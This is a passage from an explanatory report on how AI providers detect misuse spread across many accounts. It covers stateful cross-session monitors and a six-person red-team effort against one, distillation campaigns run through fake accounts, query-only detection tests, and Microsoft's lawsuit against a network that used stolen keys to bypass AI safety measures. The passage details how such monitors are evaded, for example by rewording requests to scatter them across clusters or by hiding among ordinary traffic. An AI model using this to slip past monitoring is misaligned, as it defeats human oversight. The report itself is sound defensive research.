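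Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped some conversations whose formats would have evaded a simple text search. The spam accounts were automated, so they probably belonged to one operator, but four hundred recruits with the same instructions might produce a similar cluster. Clio alone could not tell the two cases apart. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot determine what users intend, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone. Clio also handles rare topics poorly, so it might group a few hundred romance scammers' conversations with ordinary dating advice.

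It is hard to say how often that happens. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that Anthropic published no measurements of how well Clio catches coordinated abuse.

### A monitor with a shared memory

Clio examines a batch of past conversations, which may be too late to stop a hacker. Brown and colleagues wanted to catch an attack in progress, so they built what they call a stateful monitor, meaning one that remembers earlier requests. It handles each new request in five steps:

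1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation so far into an embedding.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from, and drops exact copies.
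5. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second monitor reads the request alongside the top entries on the list. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when a set number of its entries each score above a minimum and their combined score passes a second threshold. Several moderately suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review, even if none would alone.

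The clusters save a great deal of computing. Suppose a company has stored 1 million conversations and sorted them into 2,000 clusters. The number of comparisons it needs depends on the method:

Every conversation with every other: 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 500 billion

One new request with every stored conversation: 1,000,000

One new request with every cluster: 2,000

The company would have to repeat the first calculation whenever it wanted up-to-date groups, which is impractical for live traffic. The third calculation needs little computing power as long as the number of clusters grows much more slowly than the number of conversations. The second monitor uses the most computing power, but few requests reach it. About 99% of requests in the experiment passed with negligible extra delay.

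### What the experiment found

To test the monitor, the researchers took exercises from hacking competitions and divided each one among several accounts, so that every part looked like ordinary work. They told the monitors to refuse such exercises but allow normal software and defensive security work. The exercises gave the monitors something realistic to look for, and the researchers don't argue that AI companies should ban them.

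They then hid the harmful conversations among 10 or 100 times as many ordinary ones, drawn from records of coding assistants and web chats. At the higher ratio, they mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 ordinary ones. They ran 50 attack tasks against five samples of background traffic. The standard and stateful monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same safety instructions, so the difference in results should come mostly from the stateful monitor's memory.

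| Ordinary traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, more sensitive settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, more sensitive settings | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

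The last two rows show the clearest benefit. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many ordinary conversations as the stateful one. The stateful monitor also detected misuse up to 31% sooner, measured in harmful steps. In hacking, an early refusal may prevent the break-in.

The stateful monitor's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. With 10 times as much ordinary traffic as harmful traffic, it caught up to 87.2% of campaigns while refusing at most 3.09% of ordinary conversations. With 100 times as much, it had to refuse 4.30% to catch 85%. The standard monitor judges each conversation by itself, so the amount of other traffic doesn't affect its score. A recruitment network could be much better hidden than these campaigns, since the earlier example had 400 recruits and 25,000 ordinary accounts for each of them.

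Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 1.47%, would mean about 400 refusals among the 27,200 ordinary conversations, more than the number of harmful conversations hidden among them. If each of the 10 million ordinary accounts in the earlier example had one conversation, 147,000 of them would get a refusal, although that is less serious than losing an account.

The recall figures also need care because they count campaigns rather than accounts. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. A company that refused one request from one of 400 recruits would therefore have caught the network, even though the other 399 could carry on. This measure may partly explain why the standard monitor scored so much higher here than the 20% mentioned earlier, which came from a separate comparison of attack types.

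### Six people try to defeat it

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and clusters, which a real attacker could not, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again.

The researchers found two weaknesses. Changes in wording could scatter related requests among neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers responded by matching each request to several related clusters and showing the second monitor only the most suspicious entries.

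The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to find, because the attackers kept reusing variations of the same attempt under different user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra text within a single conversation helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

This is the best evidence that a shared memory could help to find recruits, because the jailbreaks were detected through repetition rather than through a goal split into parts. But the six people had 1,159 user IDs, about 193 each, which is closer to one operator with many accounts than to a network of independent recruits. Their personal habits may have made their attempts easier to match. A jailbreak also looks suspicious on its own, while a recruit's friendly message to a stranger may not.

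### Tests that assume one user has one account

Other researchers have measured how much a user's earlier requests help in detecting misuse, but most have assumed that the user keeps the same account. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues compared a monitor that evaluated single prompts with one that evaluated up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts together. They measured AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With one model, Llama-3-70B, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for a user's prompts evaluated together.

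The benchmark's method needs a stable identifier, such as an account, to connect a user's requests. Its creators accept that an attacker could switch between accounts, but argue that opening new ones takes effort, may require new payment details, and could look unusual. That argument is reasonable for a lone attacker, but an organiser with independent recruits doesn't need to open new accounts.

Isak and Dressman (2026) make the same assumption in *Magnet*. Experts list in advance the components that a harmful project would need, and the monitor keeps this checklist for each user. It ticks each component that the AI model has supplied and flags the user when enough components for one type of attack are ticked. In a set of 336 test scenarios, it caught 75.0% of the harmful cases, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6%.

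Isak and Dressman leave activity spread over several accounts to future work. They suggest that payment details, devices or network addresses could link the accounts, but independent recruits would rarely share these. A checklist also ignores repetition by design, so someone who writes 1,000 scam messages gets the same ticks as someone who writes one. Similarly, merging the checklists of 400 recruits who all do the same job would add no new ticks.

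The tests also differ in how they treat false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares the recall of 17 monitor set-ups when they may flag no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. A fixed limit is fairer than a measure such as precision, which depends on how common misuse is, since misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real life. The benchmark also checks whether the first flag arrives between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. However, 10% is a loose limit for a large service, since it would allow a million flags among 10 million ordinary accounts. Each of the roughly 6,200 transcripts involves one user and one agent, so the benchmark does not test how well a monitor compares accounts.

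*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports false alarms on plainly harmless work separately from those on harmless work that resembles an attack. The second rate would matter most for a monitor looking for recruits, because people also coordinate for harmless reasons. But the benchmark has only 14 scenarios of each kind, so a single false alarm changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

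### Split tasks and repeated small harms

When a task is split into different parts, the harm depends on somebody combining them, so a monitor that blocks one essential part may stop the whole attack. In a romance scam, however, hundreds of recruits may each ask for help with a friendly message, and nothing needs combining. Much of the harm comes from the number of people they reach, so blocking one recruit out of 400 removes only a small part of it.

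The clustering should carry over well, because recruits who follow the same lesson will often make very similar requests. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers used ChatGPT through a standard copy-and-paste routine, and that some managers had begun to hand out collections of successful prompts. Unlike a hash, an embedding can still match a prompt after a recruit changes a name or a product. The role-play accounts that Clio found are evidence that this kind of matching works with real users when the prompt is distinctive. Some of the scam workers' prompts were much plainer, such as a request for a warm, affectionate translation into Spanish, and a cluster of those would include many from honest couples.

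The rule for deciding when a cluster has enough evidence would have to change, because it counts only the highest-scoring entries. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a review requires five entries scoring at least 0.4 each and 2.5 in total. Five parts of a hacking task might each score 0.55, while 400 romance scammers score 0.2 each:

Hacking task: 5 × 0.55 = 2.75, so the second monitor reviews the cluster

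Romance scammers: 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, so it does not

The 400 scammers meet neither threshold, and 4,000 wouldn't either. To catch them, a company could also count the accounts in a cluster and look for a sudden rise, though a new school assignment could cause a similar rise.

Dropping exact copies causes a related problem. If all 400 recruits open with the same pasted prompt, the cluster's list will show it only once. But keeping every copy can crowd out other evidence, as happened when Isak and Dressman tested a monitor that kept only a user's 20 most suspicious messages. Its recall fell from 59% to 43% when they repeated one session's messages 25 times. A company could avoid both problems by keeping one copy of each prompt along with the number of accounts that sent it.

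The second monitor's instructions are partly suited to detecting recruitment networks. They treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, which fits misuse spread across many recruits. But the instructions are about hacking, and they direct the monitor to allow requests that do not form a coherent offensive pattern, so friendly messages and pictures of soldiers would usually pass. The monitor would need instructions for each type of harm, and often facts from outside the chats, such as what a dating app promises its customers. Each entry would also need an account label. The experiment labels evidence only by session, so the monitor could mistake ten sessions by one persistent user for the work of ten people.

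The response to a detection would need a bigger change. The monitor allows or refuses one request, and a recruit whose request is refused can reword it or try another company's model. To act against the network, investigators would need a list of the accounts in the cluster, when each one began using the shared prompt, and any clue to where the prompt came from. This is closer to how Anthropic used Clio, treating a suspicious cluster as the start of an investigation.

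Recruitment networks also give investigators more time. A course or a scam operation may run for months, so a company could group its conversations once a day instead of checking every request as it arrives. If the cost rises in proportion to the traffic, 10 million conversations at Clio's 2024 price would cost:

100 × $48.81 ≈ $4,900

That is affordable for a large AI company, although the staff time needed to investigate the clusters would cost far more.

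None of these changes has been tested on recruits. Brown and colleagues used software agents, simulated traffic and one type of harm, and the people in their two-month test were trying to beat the monitor, whereas recruits follow a script to earn a living. A better test would have several groups of volunteers follow a harmful routine from their own accounts, while other groups follow a harmless routine that looks similar. Researchers could then measure what share of the volunteers following the harmful routine the monitor found, and how many of the harmless groups it wrongly flagged as networks.

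## What questions alone can reveal: copying AI models through thousands of accounts

Some AI companies copy a rival's model by asking it millions of questions from thousands of accounts. These campaigns are the best-measured case of linking accounts on an AI service, because Anthropic has published how many accounts, exchanges and days several of them involved. The accounts were mostly fakes run by one organisation, so there were no recruits to identify. But the campaigns led a researcher to ask whether a provider can use questions alone to link accounts that share no card, device or address, which matters for recruitment networks too.

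### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so companies there reach it through proxy services. These services use false identities and stolen cards to open accounts, then resell access.

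Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic finding older traffic it had missed.

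The campaigns used their accounts very differently:

| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Ten days in June | 273 | 3 million | 1,100 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary user's, but one that sends 1,100 stands out, although a programmer's AI agent could send hundreds.

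Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who attributes them to "technological hegemony anxiety" and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime among the distillers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American AI companies are themselves being sued over their training material. These objections are mostly about whether copying a model is wrong and don't address Anthropic's account figures, which outsiders can't check because only Anthropic has the logs.

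### What linked the accounts, and what happened after a ban

Anthropic relied heavily on evidence other than the questions. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, similar metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Such a large shift in one day suggests that somebody was directing the accounts, although many ordinary customers also try new models quickly.

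The questions also helped reveal the copying. Alibaba added the same prompt to every request, one that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. In other campaigns, the wording varied. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. Any business might ask for that, but the request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

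Proxy services make this evidence harder to interpret. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used, so requests from the same account could have come from different organisers.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first held nearly 5,000 accounts, which used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually, so that it can act against the whole campaign.

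The US government describes the same behaviour across the industry. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and they spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider sees them all. The agencies advise AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see.

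### A test that uses only the questions

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) assumes that the provider can read every question from every account but has no useful payment, device or network records to link them. Like the stateful monitor in the previous experiment, Khilar's test compares requests from different accounts, but instead of hacking tasks it looks for any group of accounts whose questions are unusual in the same way.

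The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar developed the test on about one million messages sent from 98,331 internet addresses between April 2023 and April 2024, and treated each address as an account. This is an approximation, because a family or an office may share an address. In each trial, 50 invented accounts replaced 50 real ones and sent about 1,640 questions a week in total. Each sent about 33, as many as a typical real account, so none stood out by volume.

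The test has five steps:

1. A language model turns each question into an embedding, and the test combines an account's embeddings into a fingerprint of the subjects it asks about.
2. It compares each fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a subject everybody asks about does not count as unusual.
3. It compares the accounts with one another and picks out the group that differs from normal most strongly in the same way.
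4. It scores how concentrated that group's questions are, giving a high score to a group that keeps to one subject without sending near-copies.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of checks on past weeks.

For the last step, the test has to use past weeks as they really happened. If a provider instead estimated normal behaviour by shuffling questions among accounts, it would erase harmless coordination, such as many students asking about the same problem before a deadline, and the test would raise far too many alarms. The provider also has to keep the comparison up to date. When Khilar set the thresholds only once, using early weeks, the test raised alarms in 12% of later weeks with no campaign, instead of the intended 1%.

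That 1% is the share of weeks with a false alarm, not of users wrongly flagged. A provider running one check a week would get a false alarm about once every two years, but each one could flag several innocent people.

A method can look better than it is if its designer keeps adjusting it on the same data. Khilar therefore stopped changing the test and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used to design it. Khilar also published all 184 predictions made before the runs, including the 74 that were wrong.

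### What the test caught

On the development weeks, tests of individual accounts caught almost no campaigns. FRAUDAR, which searches for unusually dense blocks of links, did no better, catching at most 1% of campaigns even though it raised false alarms in 2.9% of weeks. The links ran from accounts to 100 broad subjects, which were probably too widely shared for 50 accounts to form a distinctive block.

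The new test did much better on the 17 untouched weeks. Khilar tried three versions. The basic version picks one group and gives more weight to accounts that differ more from normal. The second uses only the direction of each account's difference, not its size. The third checks up to 20 possible groups.

| What was added to the week's traffic | Basic version | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
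| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 50 accounts sending maths problems from a training dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half the problems replaced by ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 50 accounts sending random questions from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recruits, who use their own accounts for recipes and job applications as well as for the organiser's work. An account that sends only maths problems might differ from normal by six units in the direction of maths. If half of its questions were ordinary, the difference would fall to about three units, but its direction would stay the same. The version that considers only direction can therefore still detect fifty accounts that all differ in the same way. It caught 96% of the mixed campaigns when it examined every active account in a week instead of a sample.

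The detection rate also depended heavily on the subject of the questions. On the development weeks, the basic version caught 93% of campaigns that sent maths problems and 62% of those that sent programming tasks, but only 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions. It caught 12% of those that sent real users' questions on one narrow subject. The test works best when a group asks about something that few other people ask about. Friendly messages to strangers and thumbnails for Facebook pages are common requests, so the detection rate for recruits who ask for them would probably be closer to 12% than to 93%.

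A distiller who avoids detection by asking ordinary questions gets less useful training data. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected, then gave it school maths problems. After 3,000 questions, the easily detected campaign had raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the best campaign that escaped every version of the detection test. These results come from one small model and one maths test. A scam worker would face no such trade-off, because the requests that serve the scam already resemble other people's.

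### Innocent groups that set off the alarm

An alarm from this test shows that a group of accounts has moved to an unusual subject together, but not why. Khilar simulated an innocent customer testing a model's maths with a standard set of exam questions, sent from three or ten accounts. On the development weeks, the basic version flagged these evaluation runs in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. On the untouched weeks, the direction-only version flagged every run from ten accounts but only 34% of those from three.

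Runs based on an exam covering many subjects set off the basic version in only 2–7% of weeks. So the customers most likely to be flagged are those with a specialised interest, such as a company checking whether a model can do its accounts. A provider could often resolve these flags by asking the customer.

The alarms were accurate when there was a campaign to find. In the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts in the group the basic version flagged belonged to the campaign. But the group contained only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, so an investigator would have good leads but still need to find the rest.

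### When an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign

Better software can't remove all of these errors, as Khilar shows with a simple proof. Let α be the false-alarm rate the provider will accept, and let π be the probability that an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign in a given week. Suppose α is 1% and π is 10%.

In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the innocent group appears in about 100. The provider accepts ten false alarms in that time. Even if all ten fall in the weeks when the group appears, the test flags only ten of those 100 weeks. A week with a campaign looks exactly the same to the test, so it flags at most the same share of those:

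α ÷ π = 1% ÷ 10% = 10%

The provider can catch more campaigns only by accepting more false alarms. To catch 90% of campaigns, it would have to accept false alarms in at least 9% of weeks.

Now suppose the innocent group is a class of students who all paste in the same problem set. If such a class appears in half of all weeks, the limit falls to 2%. If one appears every week, the limit is 1%, which the provider could match by picking one week in a hundred at random.

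Paid courses can create the same difficulty. A course in running Facebook pages for local shops and a course in running pages that stir up hatred may both teach students to ask for a striking thumbnail and a short caption. If the honest course runs all year and its students ask for exactly the same things, no one can tell from the questions alone which course a group is taking. This limit doesn't apply if the questions differ, for instance because the harmful course's lessons contain a distinctive phrase, or if the test uses other evidence besides the questions.

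Moonshot's campaign may be a real case of this kind. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, while saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and were asking real questions for their own reasons, so the forwarded traffic may have looked just like that of Claude's other users. If it did, no test based on questions alone could separate the two. Khilar did not simulate such a relay and notes that one might still be detectable, for example if it mixes several people's conversations in one account. Anthropic traced the requests to Moonshot anyway, and says it generally finds proxy accounts through metadata and signs of irregular activity.

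Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large π is in practice, and it can change. Khilar measured how strongly ordinary accounts moved together, on a scale where 1 is what chance would produce, and found 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks of the same public collection. A provider would need to measure this on its own traffic before it could say what a test like this can detect.

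### Waiting for more evidence

If a campaign differs even slightly from innocent groups, a provider can find it by watching for longer. Each week's score then gives a little evidence of a campaign, and the evidence builds up. The average number of weeks needed is about:

ln(1/α) ÷ D

D measures how much an average campaign week favours the explanation that there is a campaign, on a logarithmic scale. With α at 1%, the provider needs evidence of about 100 to 1, and ln(100) is 4.6. If D is 0.5, a typical week multiplies the evidence by about 1.65, and it takes roughly nine weeks to reach 100:

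4.6 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 9.2

The wait is 92 weeks if D is only 0.05, and it never ends if D is zero. Even 92 weeks may be too long, since most recruits in the Montana pyramid scheme had left within a year.

The formula assumes that the campaign continues, that the weeks are independent, and that the provider knows how scores behave with and without a campaign. In practice the provider has to learn this from past weeks, which limits how much evidence a single week can give. With the more cautious method that Khilar tested, the basic version took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign.

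Waiting can also get round the α/π limit, because a campaign may last longer than an innocent group. Suppose that students with a deadline appear in one week out of ten, at random, and that a campaign produces the same pattern every week. The chance of seeing students two weeks running is:

10% × 10% = 1%

A provider that raised an alarm only after two such weeks would keep its false alarm rate at 1% and could catch every campaign that lasted that long. The formula also gives two weeks, since D here is ln(10), or about 2.3, and 4.6 ÷ 2.3 = 2.

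But a real class meets every week for a term, and an honest online course may run all year. Their activity in one week is not independent of their activity in the next, so a long-running pattern could come from either a campaign or a class. The provider would then need a way to distinguish them, such as checking whether the activity stops during university holidays.

### A small group among many accounts

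The campaigns in these trials were far easier to find than most recruitment networks would be, because the 50 planted accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts examined. Khilar also combined data from different weeks to build larger populations of up to 10,000 accounts. When the campaign's accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, no version of the test caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1%.

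This happened because other groups of users stood out more, so the test stopped picking the right accounts. The campaign was still unusual enough to detect. When Khilar specified which 50 accounts the basic version should score, they were above the alarm threshold at every population size. Examining up to 20 groups solved most of the problem, but only with a threshold chosen after seeing the weeks being tested, which a real provider can't do. With thresholds set in advance, that version's false-alarm rate was at best 5%.

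In the earlier example of 400 recruits among 10 million ordinary accounts, the recruits' share is 0.004%, about 600 times smaller than 2.5%. Splitting the accounts into small random groups would not help, because if each group had 250 accounts, very few of the 40,000 groups would contain even two recruits. When Khilar tried groups with one campaign account each, every version failed in all 352 trials.

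A provider could instead narrow the search with something the recruits have in common. In the same example, one ordinary account in 10,000 had the organiser's referral code, which makes 1,000 innocent accounts. Selecting everyone with the code would give:

400 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 29% recruits

That is within the range where the test worked. The questions could then help separate the recruits from the others who had the code, if the two groups asked about different things.

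### From some known members to the rest

The questions were much more useful when the provider already knew part of the campaign. Khilar started with 15 of the 50 planted accounts and added the 50 accounts whose questions differed from normal in the way most similar to those 15. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96–100% of the campaign, even when campaign accounts made up only 0.5% of the population. That share is well below the level at which the test had failed without known accounts.

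The result depends on knowing roughly how large the campaign is. If none of the 50 added accounts were already on the list, the final list would have 65 accounts, at least 15 of them innocent. A provider that wrongly guessed that the campaign had 400 members and added 400 accounts would put hundreds of innocent people on its list.

Finding the first 30%, or 120 people in a network of 400, could be difficult too. A victim's report or a journalist's tip may identify only one or two, although a payment company or the seller's own list of students could supply many more. The planted accounts also drew their questions from a single dataset, whereas recruits who adapted a lesson to their own products, or did different jobs within a scam, would resemble one another less.

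### Slowing some accounts to see whether others take over

Alibaba's move to its second pool suggests another way to link accounts. If a provider restricts one group and a second group immediately takes over the same work, somebody is probably directing both. Khilar simulated a test in which the provider slows a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks over a 12-week period and checks whether similar accounts become busier in those weeks. Because the weeks are random, a holiday or a news event is unlikely to produce the same pattern.

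The method detected every simulated campaign that moved its work to other accounts. It also flagged an innocent team with a shared list of tasks in 82–98% of runs, because colleagues took over tasks when some of the team's accounts slowed down. The suspicious groups also included legitimate accounts, and Khilar estimates that the provider would slow about 16 to 42 of these for each campaign it found.

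Independent recruits would probably not take over work from a slowed account. If one student's account slows down, another student has no reason to work harder, and the organiser may not hear about it. A test that found no transfer of work would therefore be weak evidence that the recruits had no organiser. The organiser would replace banned accounts more slowly, by advertising for new people to open them. To notice this, the provider would have to keep the banned accounts' prompts and compare them with new customers' prompts for months.

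## Acting against organisers: Microsoft's lawsuit and US consumer protection cases

Bans alone may not stop an organiser, who can open new accounts, as Alibaba did, or find new recruits. Some companies and regulators have therefore sued organisers. Microsoft sued a network that sold illicit access to its AI image service, and the FTC has sued people who sold AI-themed businesses that rarely made money. AI companies also share leads with one another, which makes it harder for an organiser who loses access to one model to switch to another.

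### The network Microsoft calls Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's security staff found that somebody was making sexualised images of celebrities with a customer's stolen access key, a code that lets the customer's software use Microsoft's AI service. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft.

Banning the account holders would have punished paying customers whose credit the thieves were using up. Other AI services have the same problem. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that assessed each account by its activity would have identified the key's owner as the attacker.

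Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139 into three tiers. Creators built the software that enabled the abuse. Providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. The sellers gave their customers detailed instructions, much as the founders of AI ModelForge allegedly taught their students.

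Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) groups the top two tiers, creators and providers, together as six people who ran the infrastructure. It also lists seven users, known only by aliases or countries. Microsoft alleges that four of them made abusive images of celebrities and that the other three gained access but apparently made nothing that broke its rules. Microsoft later put the number of users at ten.

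There were probably many more. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the network's services had over 3,500 users. If that was right, the complaint covers a tiny share of them:

7 ÷ 3,500 = 0.2%

The sender may have exaggerated, but Microsoft clearly concentrated on the people who supplied the tools. It was also suing on its own behalf, so any damages would go to Microsoft, whereas the women in the AI ModelForge case want compensation for what happened to them. The celebrities are not parties to Microsoft's case, although Microsoft says it has told the victims it knows of about the images and the lawsuit.

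### What the court let Microsoft seize

Microsoft filed the case in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, nearly five months after finding the first stolen key. It did not yet know the defendants' names, so it sued ten "John Does". The papers stayed sealed until 10 January 2025, which gave Microsoft time to act before the network knew about the case.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer and applies while a case continues. The orders let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its own servers and study it. The company also obtained faster discovery, the legal process for demanding evidence, and had evidence preserved at places that hosted parts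 of the network.

In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada says Microsoft wanted to seize the site partly to learn who was behind the operation and how they made money. An AI company usually can't learn this from its own logs. Even if prompts show what 400 recruits are doing, the company may need evidence from a seized website to find out who sells them the tools.

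The complaint cites laws on hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. The racketeering law, RICO, lets a plaintiff treat separate people as one enterprise if they work together for a common purpose. Microsoft's "Azure Abuse Enterprise" consists of the six suppliers and the four users who allegedly made abusive images. It leaves out the three users who apparently made none. A company banning a network could draw the same distinction.

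Some of the evidence for a single enterprise is thin. Microsoft says that at least two of the defendants already knew each other, but people can buy the same tool without meeting. The company has since used RICO more broadly. In June 2026 it treated two malicious programs by different developers as one conspiracy because they used the same infrastructure and operated together, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Shared infrastructure alone would not be enough to show a conspiracy, since strangers can rent from the same supplier.

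Microsoft also asked for money. As an alternative to proving its actual losses, it could claim between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations under one part of the copyright law:

2,500 × $200 = $500,000

2,500 × $2,500 = $6.25 million

It made a similar claim under another part. Such sums would be hard to collect from people in Iran or Vietnam, so the seizure probably matters more than the damages.

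The lawsuit was not solely responsible for stopping the misuse. In its complaint, Microsoft says the defendants would have continued past September 2024, three months before it sued, if it had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. But Microsoft also alleges that the scheme's communications continued until at least January 2025, so replacing the keys had not ended the network.

### How the members reacted

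Soon after the court unsealed the case, the network's members began discussing it on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. They speculated about who the John Does were and posted what they believed was one organiser's real name. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed those lawyers to blame fellow members. One message identifying an alleged provider arrived the day after the unsealing.

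These disclosures helped Microsoft name four defendants on 27 February 2025: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of Britain, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. "They started giving up information on each other", one of its investigators said. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

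A quiet ban probably would not have produced this reaction. Members learned from the lawsuit that someone was trying to identify them, which gave each a reason to blame the others. They also had a reason to lie, so a member's accusation needs support from other evidence, such as payment or website records. The tactic could still work against a course seller, because even students who have never met know whom they paid. It would be much more dangerous in a scam compound, where managers might punish a worker they suspected of informing.

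Security expert Bruce Schneier called the lawsuit a positive step in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, but was unsure it would matter in the end. He was writing before the February disclosures. The case has since named organisers, which most bans do not do. But Microsoft's list of its past operations records arrests or prison sentences for some other networks and none for Storm-2139.

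Even a final judgment might leave the allegations untested, because organisers abroad have little reason to appear in court. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* (2015), an earlier case in the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, Microsoft and a financial industry group won by default because nobody opposed them.

### What happened after other seizures

Microsoft has brought similar lawsuits against other services that equip criminals, and these give a better idea of how long the effects last. The most encouraging figures come from Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Immediately after Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, which Microsoft says closely matched the share of sign-ups it later found to be abusive. This suggests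 that the seizure removed mostly fake accounts, but an immediate drop doesn't show how many sellers later took the group's place.

Another network, Tycoon 2FA, sold tools for stealing people's logins. In early 2026, Microsoft, Europol and other partners seized 330 of its web domains. The security company CrowdStrike saw the service return to normal volumes within days, according to a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

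The Fox Tempest case allows a more direct comparison between blocking a network and suing it. The group sold certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy, and got them through more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts at Microsoft. Microsoft cancelled over 200 of the certificates in October 2025, but this did not stop the group. The court cited that failure when it granted Microsoft an injunction in May 2026, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that by then the group had tried to move its customers to another certificate service. The lawsuit made it harder for the group to operate, but it could not cover every company that the group might exploit next.

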